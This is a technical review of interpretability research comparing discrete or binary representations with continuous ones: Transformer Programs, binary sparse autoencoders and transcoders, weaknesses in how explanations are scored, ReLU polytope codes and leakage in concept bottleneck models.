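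A Transformer Program keeps its information in separate named variables, most of which take one value from a short list. Each attention head reads two variables, uses a learned rule to match them, and copies a value from the closest matching position. Some heads can also count matches. Each MLP works as a lookup table, so an MLP that reads two variables with eight possible values each has a table with 64 rows. Training starts with weighted mixtures of the possible choices, as it does in logic gate networks. In a Transformer Program, each mixture gradually narrows to a single choice.

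In one simple task, the model receives a sequence such as a1b2b2a and has to output the number that followed the final letter earlier in the sequence, in this case 1. A reader can follow the whole trained program. The first head copies each position's previous token, so the position of the 1 also holds an "a". The second head finds a number whose previous token matches the current letter, here the 1, and copies it.

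Longer programs are harder to follow. A program that sorts short sequences with over 99 percent accuracy takes about 300 lines and relies on heuristics. One head, for example, looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues describe programs for complex tasks as collections of readable functions that don't form a single readable algorithm.

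The programs scored above 99 percent on five of seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs. They also recognized names of people, places and organizations in news text better than an ordinary transformer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. But ordinary transformers scored higher on most of the algorithmic tasks, and the gap grew to more than 50 percent on the hardest version, with longer sequences and more symbols. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, because they could write correct programs by hand for many tasks where training failed to find one.

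### Reading the programs' mistakes

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these models and checked whether their complete answers were correct. On a task that ranks symbols by how often they occur, the best program got 82.89 percent of output tokens right but only 16.45 percent of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.12 and 2.73 percent.

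Reading the code helped the researchers explain some failures. One program counts how often each symbol appears in a sequence, and it scored 100 percent on a test sample. But when given seven 4s, it output six. The code showed that the program counts to seven correctly but has no "7" among its possible outputs, because none of its training examples needed one. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave correct outputs for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. An advantage of a small discrete model is that researchers can find the cause of such an error and then check every case.

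The ranking program was much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced part of the second answer to a head that correctly counts four 4s. The program multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer and adds the result to that answer's score:

| Contribution to the second answer | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
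|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count is discrete, correct and easy to name, but a reader also needs the continuous output weights to see why the count leads to a wrong answer. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes without recovering the full ranking algorithm.

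They also found that networks can lose a lot of accuracy when their choices become discrete. One addition model got 90.50 percent of complete answers right while it still used mixtures, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16 percent right. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) propose changes to narrow the performance gap with ordinary transformers. When Lee and colleagues applied their own implementation of these changes to the ranking task, average token accuracy fell from 81.78 to 64.98 percent.

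### Discrete connections, continuous values

A program can also be readable when its variables are continuous. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) train a "Discrete Transformer" in which each component makes a discrete choice of which variables to read, but the variables can be any real numbers. Attention heads copy single values, and small MLPs with ReLU-like units usually combine two values at a time. Software then searches for a short formula that reproduces each MLP's outputs.

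The program extracted for adding the last two numbers in a sequence simplifies to xₜ + xₜ₋₁. The program for finding the larger of the two simplifies to xₜ₋₁ + ReLU(xₜ − xₜ₋₁), which adds the difference only if the newer number is larger. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, but on one of the other four, accuracy was only 2 percent. They also closely reproduced five processes with continuous values, including a moving average and a damped oscillation.

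These are small models on simple tasks, and Zhang and colleagues say that some computations would need more layers as the input gets longer. For these models, they obtained short formulas without limiting the variables to a finite set of values. Restricting each component to a few identifiable inputs was enough to make its continuous output easy to describe.

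## Binary against continuous features in sparse autoencoders

Quirke and colleagues directly compared binary and continuous features, which the codebook experiments had not done. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same language models, with the same number of features active at a time. In each pair, they rounded the active features to 1 in one dictionary and left them continuous in the other.

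### Rounding active features to 1

The continuous version is a TopK SAE, which applies the top-k rule to its features:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and W_dec holds one vector for each feature. The binary version adds the rounding step, Binarise:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + b_dec

They also tried a rule called GroupMax, which divides the features into k equal groups and keeps the largest value in each. With four features and k = 2, the rules work like this:

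| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values before selection | 2.3 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| TopK | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary TopK | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary GroupMax, groups 1–2 and 3–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GroupMax switches on feature 4, despite its low value, because it only has to beat feature 3.

Most of the experiments use skip-transcoders, transcoders with an extra term, W_skip x, that carries information directly from the MLP block's input x to its output. This term is continuous in both versions, so even the binary transcoders are not fully discrete.

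The language models were SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, which have 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Most training runs used 10 billion tokens. For the smaller model, Quirke and colleagues tried several values of k and trained each version three times from different random starting points. They trained the binary versions using a straight-through estimator based on the slope of a sigmoid.

The binary SAEs were hard to train. With Adam, the optimizer used for most of the other dictionaries on the smaller model, they ended up using almost none of their features. The researchers switched to a different optimizer for them, so the binary and continuous SAEs differ in optimizer as well as rounding. The transcoder comparison is therefore a cleaner test of the effect of rounding.

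### How a language model scores the features

To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of four layers, 400 in all. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 40 passages in which it was active, drawn from all deciles of activation strength, and asked for a description. They then tested the description on 50 new passages where the feature was active and 50 random ones where it was not. There were two tests:

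- In detection, Llama reads the description and a passage, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and Llama judges whether they are tokens on which the feature is active.

Each description gets an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

If Llama labels 40 of the 50 active passages correctly and wrongly labels 10 of the others as active, F1 is 80/100 = 0.8. Labeling every passage as active gives an F1 of 100/150, or about 0.67, so that score is poor even though it is well above zero.

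### Frequent features and weighted scores

In the smaller model, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and every value of k when every feature was weighted equally. But when Quirke and colleagues replaced an MLP block with a transcoder, next-token loss rose more with a binary transcoder than with a continuous one.

The binary transcoders also had more features that were active extremely often. In layer 9, the most frequent one was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10 percent. One very frequent binary feature was active in passages about loan approval, cinnamon for weight loss, a cyclone and the United States Capitol, with no apparent pattern. Features like this tended to have low scores.

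A simple average understates how much frequently active features matter. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.3 percent of tokens and score 0.9, and one feature is active on 50 percent of tokens and scores 0.4. The simple average is 0.895. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.586, because the frequent feature accounts for 63 percent of the total weight.

The simple average measures how well a random dictionary entry is described. The weighted average is more useful to someone trying to understand the features active on a particular token. By the weighted measure, binary transcoders for the smaller model were often less interpretable than continuous ones. Quirke and colleagues judge the continuous versions slightly better overall and don't recommend binary ones for most purposes.

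Another of their experiments supports weighting by frequency. They sorted the features of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and switched off one group at a time. Almost every group had the same effect on the model's loss, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. So unreadable features were about as important to the model as most readable features that were active equally often.

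However, weighted scores are less reliable than simple averages when they come from only 100 features per layer. If a layer had 30,000 features and 20 of them were active on half of all tokens, about 94 percent of 100-feature samples would contain none of the 20. In the remaining samples, one or two features would largely determine the weighted score.

### The larger model

The results for SmolLM2-1.7B don't fit this conclusion:

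| F1 score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features do better than continuous ones on all four scores. Weighting shrinks their lead on detection from 0.17 to 0.03 but increases it on fuzzing from 0.10 to 0.14. If frequent features always cancelled the benefit of binary activations, weighting should have shrunk the fuzzing lead too.

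These figures are averages over four layers from a single training run of each version, whereas the smaller model had three runs. Three of the continuous transcoder's four scores are also close to 0.67, the score for answering yes every time. This could mean that it trained badly, in which case the binary transcoder was compared with a weak baseline. The weighted and unweighted detection scores are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

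Both versions of the larger model used the same optimizer, so the optimizer doesn't explain the gap. The lost advantage could be specific to small models, or the larger run could be a fluke. More runs at the larger size would settle this, but for now the main negative result is based on a model with 135 million parameters.

### Testing for known concepts

Sparse probing evaluates features without relying on written descriptions of them. A researcher takes some texts that contain a known concept and some that don't, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using only a few features. A high score means that those few features contain most of the information needed to distinguish the texts.

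Quirke and colleagues ran this test on transcoders for the smaller model, before and after fine-tuning them to preserve the language model's predictions:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary GroupMax | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
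| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In the paper's table, binary transcoders are already ahead in three of the four layers before fine-tuning, and their average is higher, at 69.0 against 67.3. The paper's text, however, reports that they did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Fine-tuning changed no score by more than 1.7 points, and the binary version is clearly behind only in layer 0, both before and after.

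If the table is correct, binary features did better than the paper's text suggests. Their lead in layer 27 is only 1.7 points, and their score in layer 9 has a standard error of 3.5 points. Still, this is evidence for binary features from a test that doesn't rely on a language model's descriptions.

### Is polysemanticity ineliminable?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations moved into very frequent features. If it did, polysemanticity may be "ineliminable", meaning that removing it in one place makes it appear in another. They say they cannot prove this, and they connect the idea to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is holistic and not built from logical atoms.

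The results fit this explanation. Rounding removed the weak activations, unreadable features became more common, and switching such features off harmed the model. But nobody has traced the information from the activation strengths to the frequent features. A direct test would be to predict the activation strengths in a continuous transcoder from the frequent features in its binary counterpart. If the frequent features were no better at this than other binary features, the information must have gone elsewhere or been lost.

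Frequent features may also be more meaningful than they look. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens in continuous SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. When they removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the result, it learned almost no frequent features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features had no such effect. The frequent features therefore reflected something in the model and were not just a flaw in SAE training.

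Sun and colleagues also identified what many of these features do. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others affect how certain the model is about its next token. One feature, active on 16 percent of tokens, changes the probability of words that begin with R. Descriptions based on the input text would probably miss this effect, because the pattern is in the model's next word.

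This suggests another explanation for the binary results. Binary features have to split position in a sentence into ranges, as they do with levels of sentiment, so one feature might mean "more than five words into the sentence". That feature would be active on most tokens and have one clear meaning, but someone reading a list of passages about loans and cyclones would be unlikely to notice that meaning. It is unknown whether the frequent binary features in SmolLM2 are of this kind.

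Other results from Sun and colleagues give more support to the idea that polysemanticity cannot be fully removed. Some pairs of frequent features seemed to track the main topics of the passage the model was reading, so their meaning changed from one passage to the next. The researchers strengthened one feature of a pair and asked a language model which of the two the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs they list, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages. If these features do take their meaning from context, no fixed description of them could be right for all passages.

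Training problems are another possible cause. Quirke and colleagues note that some of their dictionaries had many dead features, which are never active. The remaining features then have more to represent, so some might stand for several concepts. A binary dictionary may also need to be wider, since each feature can contribute only one fixed vector. Widening it without limit wouldn't help, because it would eventually have a separate feature for every training input.

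How much binary activations hurt performance also depends on the task. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) trained classifiers with wide layers in which only k units are active, and found that making those units binary lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points at every width. This doesn't contradict the higher error of binary transcoders, because a transcoder has to reproduce a whole vector, while a classifier needs only enough information to choose the right class. But it shows that binary training can work well.

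Quirke and colleagues suggest dictionaries with both binary and continuous features, since some concepts are graded and others are not. If a mixed dictionary removed the unreadable frequent features, their explanation would look less plausible. The earlier results would then show only that binary features represent graded information poorly.

### What the scores leave out

Detection and fuzzing test only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. This was a deliberate choice in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which introduced both tests and argues that a description should work as a binary classifier of active and inactive text. SAEBench, a common benchmark for SAEs, uses a similar score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes as the share of passages for which a language model correctly predicts whether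 the feature is active.

F1 counts every mistake equally, which suits binary features. Suppose a continuous feature is tested on 25 passages where its strength is 10 and 25 where its strength is 1, and its description identifies only the strong ones. With no false positives, F1 is 50/75 = 0.67, although the description accounts for 250/275, or 91 percent, of the feature's total activation. A description that misses half of a binary feature's active passages, also with no false positives, has the same F1 but accounts for only half of the total activation. Weighting each mistake by activation strength would give the continuous feature the higher score.

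An activation that is hard to explain matters less when it is weak, because it adds little to the reconstruction. This is a reason to give weak activations less weight, even though the argument for binary features is that nobody knows what the weak ones mean.

Both kinds of feature can also score higher than they should. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary feature that was described as responding to the verb "search" and its variants, and that had perfect scores on detection and fuzzing. It was active on words such as "searching" and "quest", but inactive on several other instances of these words in the same passages. The description was therefore incomplete despite its perfect scores.

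The test missed the problem partly because the inactive passages were chosen at random. If one passage in a hundred contained a word about searching, the chance that none of the 50 inactive passages did would be 61 percent. Passages chosen to resemble the active ones would have made the test harder. The top-k rule may also explain why the feature was sometimes off, since stronger features unrelated to searching can push it out of the top k. A complete description of the feature would have to mention this competition with other features.

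Balanced test sets make descriptions look even better. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, and its description matches 90 percent of those passages but also 5 percent of the others. On 50 active and 50 inactive passages, F1 would be about 0.92. On ordinary text it would be about 0.03, because nearly all the matches would be false positives.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a further weakness in fuzzing, which is that the highlighting can give away the answer. On test items stored by Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, a rule that only counted highlighted tokens, and was given the number highlighted in inactive items, was right 96.9 percent of the time, averaged over active and inactive items. Language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8 percent of the time. But when Chen removed the clues from the highlighting,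 the accuracy of one of these models barely changed, so it had probably not been using them. The study did not show that the clues had made any published ranking wrong.

How these items were built could affect binary and continuous features differently. In active items, Neuronpedia highlights the tokens on which the feature reaches at least 30 percent of its peak in the passage. This rule leaves out a continuous feature's weakest activations but would include all of a binary feature's. If Quirke and colleagues used the same rule, fuzzing would have been easier than detection on continuous features.

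Scores also vary with details unrelated to the dictionary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the test text, the random sample of examples, the model that writes descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. Detection was the most stable of four measures, while fuzzing was unreliable under every change.

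The results from van der Ben and colleagues cast more doubt on claims about single features than on averages. The scores of individual features changed a lot across four kinds of text, but average detection scores on one model ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. The 0.17 gap in unweighted detection between binary and continuous transcoders for SmolLM2-1.7B is much larger than that range, although van der Ben and colleagues measured detection on a different scale and did not test binary features.

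Even a reliable score may not show that a feature reflects what the language model has learned. Chen cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs for transformers with random weights scored close to SAEs for trained transformers. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes tests that don't use descriptions, such as asking a judge to pick the example that doesn't belong with the others. These tests would suit a comparison of binary and continuous features because they don't depend on how well a language model describes either kind.

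### An autoencoder trained to keep features rare

The entropy-based design in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent frequent features. It has no top-k rule. Each feature is simply on if its weighted sum is at least zero, so any number can be on at once. Training minimizes three things:

loss = reconstruction error + α_e × H + α_c × D

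H is a penalty based on how often each feature is on within a batch of 512 inputs. If feature i is on for a share pᵢ of the batch, it adds −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ to H. D sums the covariances between different features, which penalizes features that switch on and off together. α_e and α_c are small constants.

Cho and colleagues also needed a measure of activation strength, because their scoring method selects the strongest features for each token. They use what they call burstiness, log₂ |h − p|, where h is 0 or 1 and p is how often the feature is usually on. The closer this number is to zero, the more surprising the feature's current state:

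| How often the feature is on | Penalty in H | Burstiness when on | Burstiness when off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | −0.01 | −6.64 |
| 10% | 0.33 | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.14 | −3.32 | −0.15 |

The penalty is highest for features that are on about 37 percent of the time. It discourages features that are on for around half of all inputs, but it falls again for those that are nearly always on and so does not discourage them. Under burstiness, "active" does not always mean "on", because a nearly constant feature counts as strongly active when it is off. A feature that is on for 90 percent of tokens would then be described by the 10 percent where it is off, which may be a sensible way to describe it.

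### More features, lower average scores

For each token, Cho and colleagues consider only the ten features with the highest burstiness. A language model describes what a feature's tokens have in common, then judges whether the description fits other tokens selected in the same way. The score is the share of yes answers. Unlike detection and fuzzing, the test includes no tokens on which the feature is inactive, so a very broad description can score well.

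They compared their autoencoder with several others at five places in two Llama models. The TopK SAE, with 15 active features per token, was the most consistent competitor. The scores below come from GPT-4.1, and a feature counts as in use if it was strongly active on more than eight tokens:

| Model and layer | TopK: features in use | TopK: average score | Binary: features in use | Binary: average score |
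|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 5 | 3,531 | 0.445 | 3,012 | 0.439 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 9 | 3,179 | 0.461 | 4,675 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 | 3,417 | 0.452 | 5,464 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 14 | 2,702 | 0.418 | 6,120 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, layer 20 | 3,234 | 0.425 | 9,308 | 0.348 |

The binary autoencoder had the most features in use everywhere except layer 5, but its average score was lower than the TopK SAE's in all five places. Cho and colleagues argue that it finds additional, complex features that are hard to put into words. Their low-scoring examples include word fragments that end in "em" and function words that occur in similar contexts. The first has a simple description that the language model missed, which partly supports their argument.

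They also report that the binary autoencoder has the best average score once its low-scoring features are removed. In layer 11, its best 3,500 features average 0.574. But they didn't remove the TopK SAE's low-scoring features. Their figures imply that removing only the features with a score of zero would raise the TopK average to 0.575 in layer 11 and 0.564 in layer 14, where the best binary features average 0.496. The binary autoencoder still has more features with a score above zero, but its average is no longer higher when low-scoring features are removed from both.

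The number of features is also hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues point out that a binary autoencoder has to split a continuous property, such as the amount of red in a colour, across several features. Some of the additional features may therefore each represent part of a property that a continuous SAE represents with a single feature.

The binary autoencoder's reconstruction error was about 25 to 100 percent higher than the TopK SAE's in all five places, although the paper reports no significant difference from the other methods. In layer 14, the binary autoencoder's error was more than 1,000 times that of an SAE with ordinary ReLU features, but that SAE's features had much lower scores.

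A smaller experiment, in layer 11, comes closer to testing the effect of the number of levels. Cho and colleagues combined several bits into one feature before reconstructing the activation. For example, the bits 1, 0 and 1 have the value 5 as a binary number, and dividing by the maximum of 7 gives a strength of 0.71. They kept the number of combined features the same and used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for scoring:

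| Bits per feature | Levels | Reconstruction error | Features in use | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Increasing the number of activation levels from two to 16 reduced the error by 40 percent without lowering the average score. If graded activations made features harder to interpret, the score should have fallen. But the scoring method gives little weight to weak activations, so the score might not reflect the problem that binary features are supposed to solve.

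The two studies found opposite patterns. In SmolLM2, Quirke and colleagues found that binary features had higher unweighted scores and that more of them were active very often. In Llama, Cho and colleagues found that binary features had lower scores than TopK features, and they report no very frequent ones. The studies differ in how they select, train and score features, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The Llama results suggest that binary activations don't always produce very frequent features. But the lower scores there are also consistent with unreadable information having moved into many rare features instead of a few frequent ones.

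### Related work in 2026

No direct replication of either study appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest new work compresses whole documents. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) train a model to reconstruct text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a text's meaning, from a small number of bits. For 127,600 news items, they used 16 bits, with a target of six on per item. A penalty evens out how often each bit is on, and each ended up on for 34 to 40 percent of items.

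All 16 bits are therefore on far more often than the features that worry SAE researchers. A bit that is on for a third of the news items cannot stand for a narrow topic, so Iacus and Qi also interpret combinations of bits. The items produced 12,174 different combinations, of which 4,445 occurred only once. The full combinations also depend partly on the random starting point of training. Iacus and Qi warn that their penalties do not guarantee meaningful bits.

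A penalty of this kind could help test the claim about ineliminable polysemanticity. One could add the same limit on feature frequency to both binary and continuous transcoders, train each several times on SmolLM2-1.7B, and compare weighted scores at equal next-token loss. The losses need to match because a binary transcoder with a higher loss may have more readable features only by representing less of what the model does. Quirke and colleagues mention that Smith and colleagues tried to discourage frequent features in SAEs and did not find the approach especially promising, but Smith and colleagues didn't compare binary with continuous activations.

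## What the strength of an activation tells

If a network works almost as well without its activation strengths, a reader can look only at which units are on. Researchers can test this by rounding the activations of an ordinary network.

### Rounding after training

In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) converted the activations in the last hidden layer of an image classifier to 0 or 1, using the median activation as the threshold. Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 90.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2 to 70.7 percent on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. The on/off pattern therefore keeps most, but not all, of the information the classifier uses. Some of the loss may have occurred because the output layer was trained on continuous values and not retrained on binary ones.

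Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, avoided that problem by training a simple classifier on already rounded features. They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models to detect toxic text, harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For each text, they added up a feature's activations over all tokens and set the feature to 1 if the total was above 1, and to 0 otherwise. The classifier did better with these features than with word counts or the model's hidden state at the last token. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token, without rounding them, sometimes worked slightly better still.

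This method discards both how often and how strongly a feature is active. A feature with an activation of 0.3 on each of four tokens has a total of 1.2 and counts as on, while a feature with a single activation of 0.9 counts as off. The classifier also only has to give a yes or no about a whole text, and it has at least 16,000 features to choose from. The strengths might matter more if the task were to rate how toxic a text is.

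Rounding can also keep more than two levels. The GPT-2 calculation by Ayonrinde and colleagues uses 7 bits per strength because it assumes 8-bit rounding and drops the sign, as SAE activations are never negative. They tested coarser rounding only on SAEs for handwritten digits, where using about 5 bits per active feature, or 32 levels, changed the squared error by roughly 0.0001, against a target error of 0.0150. A reader of those features can therefore ignore fine differences in strength. But two levels may be too few, since adding levels lowered the error of Cho and colleagues' binary autoencoder.

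The thesis *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* argues for reading ReLU layers as "bit vectors", with one bit per unit, partly because an activation's strength depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, but doesn't change its on/off state or the function the network computes. Raw strengths of 5 in one unit and 0.5 in another therefore don't show which unit matters more.

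Bit vectors take up a sixtieth of the space that the original activations do. The thesis uses them in Quant-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the parts of an image that matter for a classification. Two common tests measure the quality of such maps. In the version of the deletion test used in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), researchers grey out pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and track how the network's score for the class falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score (*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, 2025). On ResNet-50, a standard image network, Quant-CAM beat the older method Score-CAM by 8 percent on deletion and 2 percent on insertion, and took minutes instead of hours. It performed about as well as gradient-based methods.

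The on/off states of a network's units are enough to show which part of an image the network relied on. But a heat map doesn't explain what any unit represents, and the tested network still computes with its full activation strengths.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, round SAE features to on or off to measure how monosemantic they are. They treat each image as the set of features that are on for it. Suppose a "wings" feature is on for two images. The first also has "beak", "feathers" and "sky", and the second has "beak", "feathers" and "tree". The images have five different features between them and share three ("wings", "beak" and "feathers"), so their overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. The score for "wings" is the average overlap across up to 1,000 random pairs of images where it is on.

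An older score uses continuous activations and a second neural network that judges how similar the images are. For SAEs trained on the image model DINOv3, its correlation with the score based on rounded activations was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For the image-and-text model CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The low correlations don't necessarily count against rounding, because the older score is less trustworthy for CLIP, which tends to represent even unrelated images with similar vectors.

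The rounded score loses the difference between strong and weak activations. A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds its average in the training data. A sparse feature is off for most images, so if the average includes those images, it is close to zero and nearly every weak activation counts as on. The score also depends on what else is in the images. A feature for the colour red could have one clear meaning and still score low, because red things appear in very different scenes.

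### The binary pattern in a ReLU network

A ReLU network has an exact binary description even before anyone rounds it. Black, Sharkey and colleagues call this view of networks the polytope lens. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = A + 2B

Once we know which units are on, we can replace the network with a single linear formula:

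| Unit A | Unit B | Output with ReLU units | Output with step units |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 2 |
| on | on | 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 | 3 |

Each pattern corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, called a polytope. The inputs (2, 1) and (4, 1) each switch on both units, so they lie in the same region and the same formula applies, but the outputs are 4 and 10. A reader therefore needs the strengths of the ReLU units to calculate the output, whereas with step units the pattern alone would be enough.

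For deeper networks, Black and colleagues give each region a code with one bit for each neuron in the layers they study. The codes of neighbouring regions differ in one bit, and the formulas in those regions are usually similar. They therefore expected inputs with similar codes to have similar meanings. They found groups with a single clear meaning both when they grouped inputs by code and when they grouped them by continuous activations.

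Black and colleagues point out that the codes preserve much of the information about strengths, so this doesn't show that strengths are unnecessary. Suppose a unit's activation feeds three later units, which switch on when it passes 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If the first two are on and the third is off, the activation must be between 2 and 3. A long enough list of on/off states can determine a strength quite precisely.

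The same example shows that an activation's strength can affect its meaning, because a growing activation crosses the thresholds of later units and changes the formula that applies. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Many such changes of class happened at large strengths, where there were few boundaries between regions, although the researchers had expected them where many boundaries lie close together. The regions therefore explain only part of the effect.

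The binary description is also hard to use. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and grouping similar codes gives each input one label instead of several features that a reader could understand separately. Black and colleagues are not sure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They also found directions that kept a single meaning across many regions, and a reader can interpret those without the codes.

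A network with GELU units has no sharp boundaries. For the input (1.1, 0.1), the weighted sums of A and B are 0.2 and 1, and the ReLU network applies the last formula in the table and outputs 2.2. If the units are GELUs, A's gate is open with probability 0.58 and B's with probability 0.84, so the output is a weighted average of all four formulas, which is 1.80. The last formula has a weight of 49 percent, the one for B alone 35 percent, the one for A alone 9 percent, and the one that always gives zero 7 percent. An exact code for a GELU network therefore needs probabilities instead of bits. GPT-2, one of the models that Black and colleagues studied, has GELU units, so its binary codes are only approximate.

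### Soft and hard concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the units in advance, which makes it easier to check whether activation strengths carry information beyond the named concepts. Soft models pass on a probability for each concept, such as 0.8 for "black wings", while hard models pass on only 0 or 1. These probabilities can leak information about the label even when the concepts are unrelated to the task.

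Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. They removed every four and five from the data, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were false for every remaining image. A second network had to decide from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It should have been right half the time, but was right 69 percent of the time.

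The first network had finished training before the second began, so it could not have learned to encode hidden information about whether digits were odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". A nine, for instance, might get a slightly higher probability of being a four than a zero does, so the probabilities also reflect the digit's general shape.

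*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage in bits:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the hard concept values, and ĉ the soft ones. H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the values after the bar. In the digit experiment, c is always (0, 0), so one bit of uncertainty remains about whether the digit is odd or even. Guessing correctly 69 percent of the time from the soft values implies at most 0.89 bits of remaining uncertainty, so those values leaked at least 0.11 bits per image.

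This formula measures only what soft values add to hard ones. If hard values themselves carry unintended information, it counts none of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they can carry a lot. They drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side on which an image fell as a meaningless "concept". They then tried to tell odd from even digits among zeros, ones, sixes and sevens:

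| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so with 100 concepts the hard values provide two thirds of the improvement over guessing that the soft values do. This works for the same reason as the polytope codes. Knowing which side of each of 100 boundaries an image is on narrows down where it lies. Rounding reduces leakage but does not prevent it, and hard values carry more unintended information as the number of concepts grows.

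A missing concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three random numbers for each example and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. They gave the models named concepts for only the first two numbers. If the concept values are strictly on or off, the best possible accuracy is 75 percent, because the two values agree and determine the answer half the time, and the model has to guess the rest of the time. A soft model that learned the concepts and the task together was more than 90 percent accurate. Its two concept values also contained information about the third number, which their names did not indicate.

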